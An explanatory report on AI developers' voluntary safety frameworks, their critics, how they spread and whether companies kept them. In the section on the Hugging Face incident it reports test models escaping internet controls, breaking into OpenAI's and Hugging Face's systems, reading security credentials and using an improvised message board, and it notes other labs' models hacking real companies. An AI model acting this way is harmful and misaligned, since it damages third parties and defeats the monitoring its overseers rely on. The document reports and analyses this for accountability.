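The most detailed criticism came from Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI. His *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) compared the new policies with how other dangerous industries manage risk. A nuclear regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, for instance one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers must then show that their design stays below that limit. Anthropic had named some worrying abilities but had not stated how likely a disaster would be at each level or what likelihood would be unacceptable.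 The company said it was "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the world, which could have meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

He also objected to the name "responsible scaling". In an informal survey, forecasters and safety researchers he knew put the annual chance of extinction from an ASL-3 model at several per cent, given how poorly anyone could measure such a model's abilities. He suggested that at 1 per cent, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate term. The absence of a catastrophe since May 2025 doesn't refute the estimates, because at a risk of a few per cent a year, most years would pass without one.

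*Responsible Scaling*, a review by the Washington think tank IAPS, also called for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. In its example, a company that set its ASL-4 threshold at an annual risk of one in 10,000 before safeguards would set its ASL-3 threshold at one in a million.

One objection is that such figures would be guesses, since nobody has watched thousands of powerful AI models operate for decades, and a made-up probability can give more false comfort than an honest description. Campos replied that nuclear engineers had faced the same difficulty in the 1970s and had learned by trying. His argument is stronger, because a company that decides to release a model has implicitly judged the risk acceptable, and if it has to write down a figure, others can at least challenge it.

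Campos also wanted companies to look systematically for dangers nobody had thought of, whereas Anthropic tested for a short list it had chosen itself. He thought an exception for emergencies "kills commitments", since every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals.

One supporter of the policies found the critique frustrating. He replied in a comment that everyone agreed the policies were insufficient, and that the real question was whether they would make better laws easier or harder to pass. He expected them to help, because new chances to legislate would keep arising as AI became more important to the economy. Campos expected companies to use weak policies as a model for weak laws, and he doubted there would be time to correct the mistake.

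Christiano, who made the largest claim for the policies, estimated that very good ones, well carried out, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, for example from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. He did not think this would make AI safe, and he thought it reasonable to object that a private company imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not being "responsible". In the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a sceptic thought that a pause of a few years could not achieve anything like that reduction. When Christiano explained that he was assuming international regulation as well, the sceptic moved a little, to a reduction of about 1.25 times. They still disagreed about how hard it is to make very capable AI do what people want. Extra time is extremely valuable if a thousand times more effort would probably solve that problem, but if it probably would not, a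 pause mostly postpones the danger.

### How the predictions of 2023 turned out

Anthropic predicted in September 2023 that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and they became relevant twenty months later. ARC Evals hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, although people still disagree about how strong those frameworks were.

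Hubinger expected governments to build on voluntary policies, and they have partly done so. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, find growing international convergence on if-then policies. In December 2025 New York joined California in requiring large developers to have safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice has similar provisions. But these rules largely let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and governments have not introduced the mandatory pauses Hubinger had in mind. In early 2025 a reader looking back at his essay concluded that voluntary policies were reasonable and useful but that only regulation could turn them into "pauses done right". Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

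He was too optimistic about testing. He had written that careful engineering could make tests of a model's abilities reliable, and that testing its intentions would be the hard part. Anthropic now says that the science of testing is not good enough to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. This has weakened one of the best arguments for the policies, which was that a clear warning from one company's tests would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic found that it could not make a strong case to others when it was uncertain itself.

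Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready was never fully tested. When the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, those safeguards were ready, so the policy did not require a pause. A harder test would have been a model that needed safeguards nobody could yet build. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, before it had declared any model to be at that level.

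## How did safety frameworks spread across the industry?

Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to eleven other companies in about eighteen months, with much of the pressure coming from governments. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies in autumn 2023. In May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework by February 2025. Growth stalled after the deadline. METR listed twelve companies with a framework in March 2025 and the same twelve in December.

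### The British request before Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before her government's summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas she asked them to cover. Six of these, including red-teaming and the security of model weights, had already appeared in the White House pledges.

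One of the new areas was "responsible capability scaling", another name for the idea behind Anthropic's policy. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said this included deciding in advance when to slow down or pause.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, and the government's list also includes Inflection. The government had asked the companies to outline what they did, so a company could answer without promising to pause anything. Officials wrote that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action, but only Anthropic had published a full policy for it. The summit produced a promise of government testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of four developers had not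 given the agreed access by April 2024.

The request brought a small American non-profit's proposal into official language. Google DeepMind published its own framework seven months later and wrote that the "broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed the framework.

### The second and third frameworks

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and credited other organisations' responsible scaling policies with contributing to the field. The company promised to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, both before and after adding safeguards. The score before safeguards would come partly from versions specially trained for misuse, to show the worst case, and would determine how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights.

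OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. In biology, for example, "high" meant that the model would let someone who had taken an introductory university course create a known biological threat. If OpenAI's safeguards could not prevent that, it could develop the model further but not release it. Development had to stop only at "critical", which meant that the model would let anyone create such a threat or let an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

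Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a way to deal with future risks beyond those of present models. The framework is based on "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given area. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, whereas Anthropic had promised to test after every fourfold increase.

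| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Catastrophic misuse; autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; acceleration of AI research |
| Form of threshold | One safety level for the whole model | A score from low to critical in each category | One or two critical levels in each area |
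| Example: biology | Substantially more risk than from search engines and textbooks | High: people with basic training could create a known threat | Significant help to a non-expert in developing a known threat |
| Response to a crossed threshold | The safeguards set for that level | Tighter security; no release until safeguards bring the score down to medium | A response plan, which the company would write at that point |
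| Response if safeguards are not ready | Stop training | No release above medium; no further development above high | Put release or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests |

Google DeepMind's version was the least binding. Google DeepMind (2024) described five levels of security and four levels of protection against misuse, but did not yet decide which level each dangerous ability required, so a reader could not tell how well the company would guard a model that helped amateurs make biological weapons. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". Google DeepMind had called the framework exploratory and planned to put it into practice by early 2025, before it expected the risks to arrive.

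The three companies also disagreed about what a threshold should apply to. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated individual abilities, while Anthropic based its levels on a broader view of the model. Rating abilities separately lets a company match its safeguards to the danger each one poses, and Anthropic moved in that direction when it rewrote its policy in October 2024.

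### The Seoul commitments

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI. Seven of them had not signed the White House pledges, and all seven except xAI were based outside the United States. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four additions on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies Minimax and 01.AI.

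The text, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), begins by repeating all eight subjects of the White House pledges as current good practice. It then sets out three outcomes:

- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models.
- They are accountable for doing so, which means assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
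- They are open about their approach with outsiders, including governments, except where openness would add to the risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

The first outcome contains the promises that the White House pledges lacked. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It would continue developing or releasing a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds. They had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

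This was a pause commitment from sixteen companies at once, including some that had shown little interest in the idea. Its strength depended on thresholds that the companies would set themselves. The governments required that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not set a minimum standard or say who would judge this. The companies could also change their approach if they publicly explained why. The promises applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so smaller developers could argue that they had little to report.

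### Who published a framework?

| | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Minimax, 01.AI |

At most ten of the first sixteen signatories can therefore have met the deadline, which was 10 February according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first versions that month, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung wrote about AI that runs on its devices. The companies had also promised more than publication, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group,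 concluded that most signatories had failed to meet every component, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

In December 2025, METR still listed the same six signatories as having no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, again urged Mistral to publish one. It is unclear whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has a framework. The Future of Life Institute recorded Z.ai's framework as published in November 2025, but the 2026 index reports that the company has none. If Z.ai has one, it is the only signatory known to have published its first framework in the sixteen months after the deadline.

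### What the frameworks have in common

According to METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve companies describe safeguards on the use of their models, some form of accountability and a way to revise their framework. All except Naver promise to protect model weights, and all except Cohere mention chemical or biological weapons.

The frameworks agree less on the parts that would force a company to act. Nine set capability thresholds, but those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not, which leaves it vague what would trigger any if-then commitment. Only seven companies say they will draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that step, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

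Companies that watch for the same danger can set very different thresholds for it. Six companies have a threshold for automating AI research. The lower of Anthropic's two was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Amazon's only one is a model that could replace human researchers completely, so Anthropic might have to strengthen its safeguards at a much lower level of capability than Amazon would.

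Companies also differ in what they compare a model with. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which could include a rival's model, and Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Amazon and Meta could therefore argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because a rival's model is already as dangerous. Anthropic's first policy had ruled out this marginal-risk reasoning.

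xAI took yet another approach, setting numerical limits on how its models behave. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. It must also lie less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to be dishonest. Outsiders can check such limits far more easily than a phrase like "significant help", but a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. The limit on forbidden answers also measures refusals, not knowledge.

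The frameworks have not steadily converged. In 2024 Google DeepMind said its framework might later cover models that act against people, and by September 2025 it had added both that risk and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had meanwhile removed persuasion from the risks it formally tracked, so the two companies had in effect swapped positions on whether a safety framework should cover a model's power to influence people. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company's framework more than a B minus.

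### China's separate commitments

The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The document's six parts cover safety teams and risk management, testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research.

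Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found parts of the Chinese companies' commitments so similar to the Seoul text that he thought the drafters had drawn on it directly. Both sets of signatories promised red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, and internal structures for managing risk. The Chinese companies went further on data and infrastructure, and they promised suitable precautions for open-source projects, where they are especially competitive.

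The signatories agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but did not commit to holding back a model that exceeded them. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy.

These promises may still matter more in China than similar ones in the West. The think tank that announced them belongs to the industry ministry, and the same industry alliance was involved in earlier recommendations that became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Companies there therefore have reason to see such commitments as a sign of future regulation.

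Evidence about Chinese companies' compliance is mixed. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, reissued the domestic commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from the reissued version and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. But Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi-monthly Update* (2025) records that eighteen companies disclosed that summer how they had carried out the domestic commitments. DeepSeek was reportedly among them, so its absence from the reissued version is weak evidence that it had withdrawn.

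The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. They also tested Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities, using software from Britain's AI safety institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated that assessment in February 2026. The laboratory has shown that such a framework is workable in China, but the laboratory cannot bind commercial developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published a framework by June. The index's reviewers described reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced AI. Chinese companies could answer that a voluntary document would only duplicate the state regulation they already work under.

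### Why the later summits turned to other subjects

The meeting at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit. The one in Paris in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi a year later was the AI Impact Summit. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces how the summits' focus steadily broadened from existential risk to the effects of AI on ordinary life.

Politics explains part of the change. Each host could shape the agenda, and the Biden administration, which had obtained the White House pledges, left office three weeks before the Paris summit. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Companies made no new joint commitment there comparable to the one they made in Seoul. On safety, they mainly delivered the frameworks they had already promised, and OpenAI (2025) published an account of how it was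 carrying out its commitments. China launched its safety association alongside the summit, and the association's founding document called for early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks.

India was the first summit host from the Global South, and it had different priorities. Most countries buy frontier AI rather than build it, so their urgent questions may be whether it works in their languages and how it affects jobs. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from safety towards adoption and development, while American officials promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models.

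The companies' promises in New Delhi matched that agenda. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta joined Indian developers such as Sarvam in making two commitments. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), they promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and other matters, and to test models in more languages and settings.

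Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments". The second is relevant to safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But neither limits what a company may build or release, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken the first.

The change of subject also meant the six signatories without a framework faced no new summit deadline. Pressure on the others came increasingly from legislation. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached.

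## Have companies kept their promises?

Companies have kept many of their promises in some form, but often late, and in many cases outsiders cannot tell whether a promise was kept. Companies have done best on promises with a date or a visible product, such as a published safety framework. The pledge that has gone worst is OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research, which people close to the research team say the company never came near to honouring. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the hardest to judge. Its models broke into another company's systems during tests, months after two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. The company then slowed work on its strongest model, partly because of a threshold in its own framework.

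### Two scoring studies

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of the 2023 White House pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats to its model weights, and scored all sixteen signatories using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

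A company got a point if the researchers found one of its own documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. If they found none, it got zero, whether or not it had done the work. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controlled its own score. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly.

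This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was only 17 per cent but a lack of disclosure is only weak evidence of neglect. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably still disclose more without harming their security, finances or reputation.

The method can also overrate a company, because nobody inspected the programmes described in the documents. A company that writes well about a weak programme could outscore one that publishes little about a good one. The 53 per cent is best read as the share of indicators for which companies have published evidence, and the share they have actually met could be higher or lower.

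Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the promises themselves. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development.

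The benchmark is demanding, and its criteria follow a scheme proposed by Siméon Campos and colleagues. Campos, who co-wrote the study, had called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong" in 2023. Readers who think nuclear power is the wrong comparison will not find a median of 18 per cent very worrying.

It is harder to dismiss the study's finding that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. The typical framework therefore contains about a third of what companies have already been willing to promise between them. The gap is widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best existing practices would score 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Companies could copy much of this governance from other industries without waiting for new science.

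Wang and colleagues measured disclosed conduct, while Stelling and colleagues measured the content of promises, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A company can keep every promise in a framework that scores 8 per cent, because the framework contains so little to break. Anthropic's framework contains more that outsiders can hold the company to, so there are also more chances to catch the company breaking a promise.

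### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

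Fortune (2024) reported within days that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent, and all of the magazine's sources agreed on this. Quartz, relaying the report, added that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice-president of research, repeatedly declined the team's requests for more chips than its budget allowed. According to a summary by the news site gentic.news, a later New Yorker investigation put the real share at 1 to 2 per cent, again citing people close to the team.

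The wording of the pledge was part of the trouble. One of Fortune's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, the team was on schedule even by The New Yorker's figure, but it did not last until the fourth year.

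US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". In its reply, OpenAI widened the purpose from controlling superhuman AI to AI safety in general, and did not say how much of the computing power it had used so far.

The four years end in July 2027, so strictly speaking OpenAI has not yet broken the pledge. It could still meet the target quite easily, because a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023 is a small part of what it has now. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this, since the company did not publish the 2023 total along with the pledge. But the pledge failed for the team it was supposed to benefit. The evidence for this comes mostly from unnamed people, but several of them gave the same account, and Leike wrote on leaving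 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### Late documents from Google and xAI

In the sixth White House commitment, companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model within the pledge's scope, including their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a short model card about three weeks later, and a fuller account of the tests only towards the end of April.

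That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, which included being open about how it handled risk and the part outsiders played in testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had earlier said that the model card was missing because the March version was an experimental release.

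Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for a model card, so Google can argue that it was never late. But a model card is meant to help people judge a model they can already use, and the public could use this one from the first day. Google also chose the label "experimental" itself, and if that label suspends the duty to report, a company can postpone any report indefinitely.

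xAI did set itself a date. It published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline, and planned to release an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to future models. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments, pointed out in May that the three months had passed without a new version or any acknowledgement from the company. xAI released Grok 4, its most powerful model at the time, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August.

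xAI's delay was a clear breach, though less serious than the failure of other signatories to publish any framework. It was easy to verify because the commitment had a date, whereas the dispute about Gemini depends on what counts as a release.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its new models for dangerous abilities. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through the company's Preparedness Framework. According to a July 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a May launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the Post's sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

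A member of the team responsible for the tests disagreed. He said a week was enough to complete them, and that company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. He conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards decided not to do it that way again. OpenAI denied cutting corners, said it had held back some of the model's audio and visual features for further safety work, and promised to allow more time in future.

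OpenAI kept its promise as worded, because the White House text did not say how long tests should last. Because there was a fallback version, a bad result could also have changed what the company released. But nobody had much time to interpret an ambiguous result. The team had warned OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have to work quickly.

### The Hugging Face incident

During an OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026, several models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The models were running "under reduced safeguards", and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

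According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code collections. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to the models' attempts to complete the tests. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools did not work, which may have encouraged the behaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the breach the most severe activity of its kind by its models to date.

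OpenAI had several chances to stop it. In late May an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same message board, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of these signals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

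*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by Business Standard, found that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. According to a Chinese-language summary of the Times story by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

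The employees are unnamed, but the Times saw the messages, and OpenAI has since confirmed part of what worried the employees. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. After releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI also promised more time for safety tests, but in their reported answer in 2026, its executives again put the release date first.

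The breach itself did not clearly break any specific promise. OpenAI had agreed in the White House pledges to test its models for hacking ability, and it was doing so. Its framework reserved the strictest controls on development for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, only High. In Seoul the company had promised to manage the risks of its frontier models. That promise covers the incident, but it is so broad that a company could be said to have broken it after almost any accident, or to have kept it by taking almost any precaution. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

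Other developers had also made detailed promises to look for dangerous abilities but had promised much less about how safely they would do it. Meta told a model to attack an imaginary company inside a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website had the same name. Anthropic reported three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta and Anthropic both blamed the same contractor, Irregular, for mistakenly leaving the tests connected to the internet.

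### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

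OpenAI paused some of Astra's training before it rated the model Critical. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it suspended research work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then restored it piece by piece. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, including some of the training for Astra. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the breach. The announcement of 7 August led to further restrictions, and on 18 August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that this run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its first such rating for any model, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release the same day.

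Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how one interprets its actions in those weeks. In its favour, the company treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, and accepted delays it describes as costly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

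On a stricter reading, the framework called for a halt and OpenAI carried out only a partial one, pausing just the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. By the time it issued the formal rating, it had also written and applied the safeguards, so the requirement for a full halt never took effect. A company that chooses when to issue a rating has much control over what the rating requires it to do.

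OpenAI also supplied the evidence that the safeguards were adequate. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also recreated the conditions of the July breach and left tempting targets within reach. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI had just experienced, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

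OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It admitted that this would block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Safety frameworks are meant to make companies hold back finished products in cases like this, and outsiders could see that OpenAI had done so.

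Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic's models had recently hacked three outside organisations, although a contractor's error had given them the opportunity.

### Would companies have done the same without promising?

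Companies may have kept some promises by doing what they would have done anyway. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum, for instance, were probably planning it before they signed the pledge to set up or join such a body. The same may be true of the high scores in the White House study. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Forum scored highest, and that companies which had signed earlier tended to score higher. The largest developers probably signed first because they already had safety teams and testing programmes to point to, though signing early may have improved their behaviour. The researchers looked for anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, so work that began before the pledges could also earn points.

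One proposed remedy is for companies to report, six months after making a promise, what they have done about each part of it, including whether they have changed their plans.

OpenAI's account of August 2026 is detailed enough to separate the effects of the Hugging Face breach from those of its framework. OpenAI first restricted its research straight after the breach, before it had its results on Astra. The breach explains these restrictions, and OpenAI would probably have imposed them without a framework. It had been publicly embarrassed, and later that month Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. On 7 August, however, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it gives the possible Critical rating as the reason. A threshold it had written down well in advance therefore seems to have changed what it did, even though the company estimates that monitoring adds roughly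 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. But the breach had already made OpenAI more cautious, so the framework may have affected when and how it imposed these controls more than whether it did.

The Seoul deadline is better evidence that a promise can change behaviour, since it is hard to think of another reason for four competitors to publish their first frameworks in the same month. But the governments set the date and left the contents to the companies, and the SaferAI scores suggest that the resulting frameworks were not strict.

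Companies sometimes do useful things they never promised. After the July breach, OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days of access to information about it, and the researchers published a 91-page report. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to make so much detail public. Much of what outsiders can say about the company's failures comes from its voluntary disclosures, so OpenAI would have been harder to criticise if it had disclosed less.

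## Why have companies loosened their promises?

Companies mostly blame competition. A developer that stops to build safeguards may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and by April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reserved the right to relax their own requirements if rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It had also found that it could not reliably tell when a model crossed a threshold, and that it might be unable to build some of the promised safeguards alone. That November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but the new policy did not automatically require it to stop anything.

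### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example, which Williams and Freund quote, was "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it. A commercial rival with weak safeguards would probably not have qualified.

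Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. A footnote in version 2 of its policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. From then on, the promise to pause was firm only while no equally advanced rival was less careful.

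OpenAI added a similar clause when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because the other developer must already have released the system.

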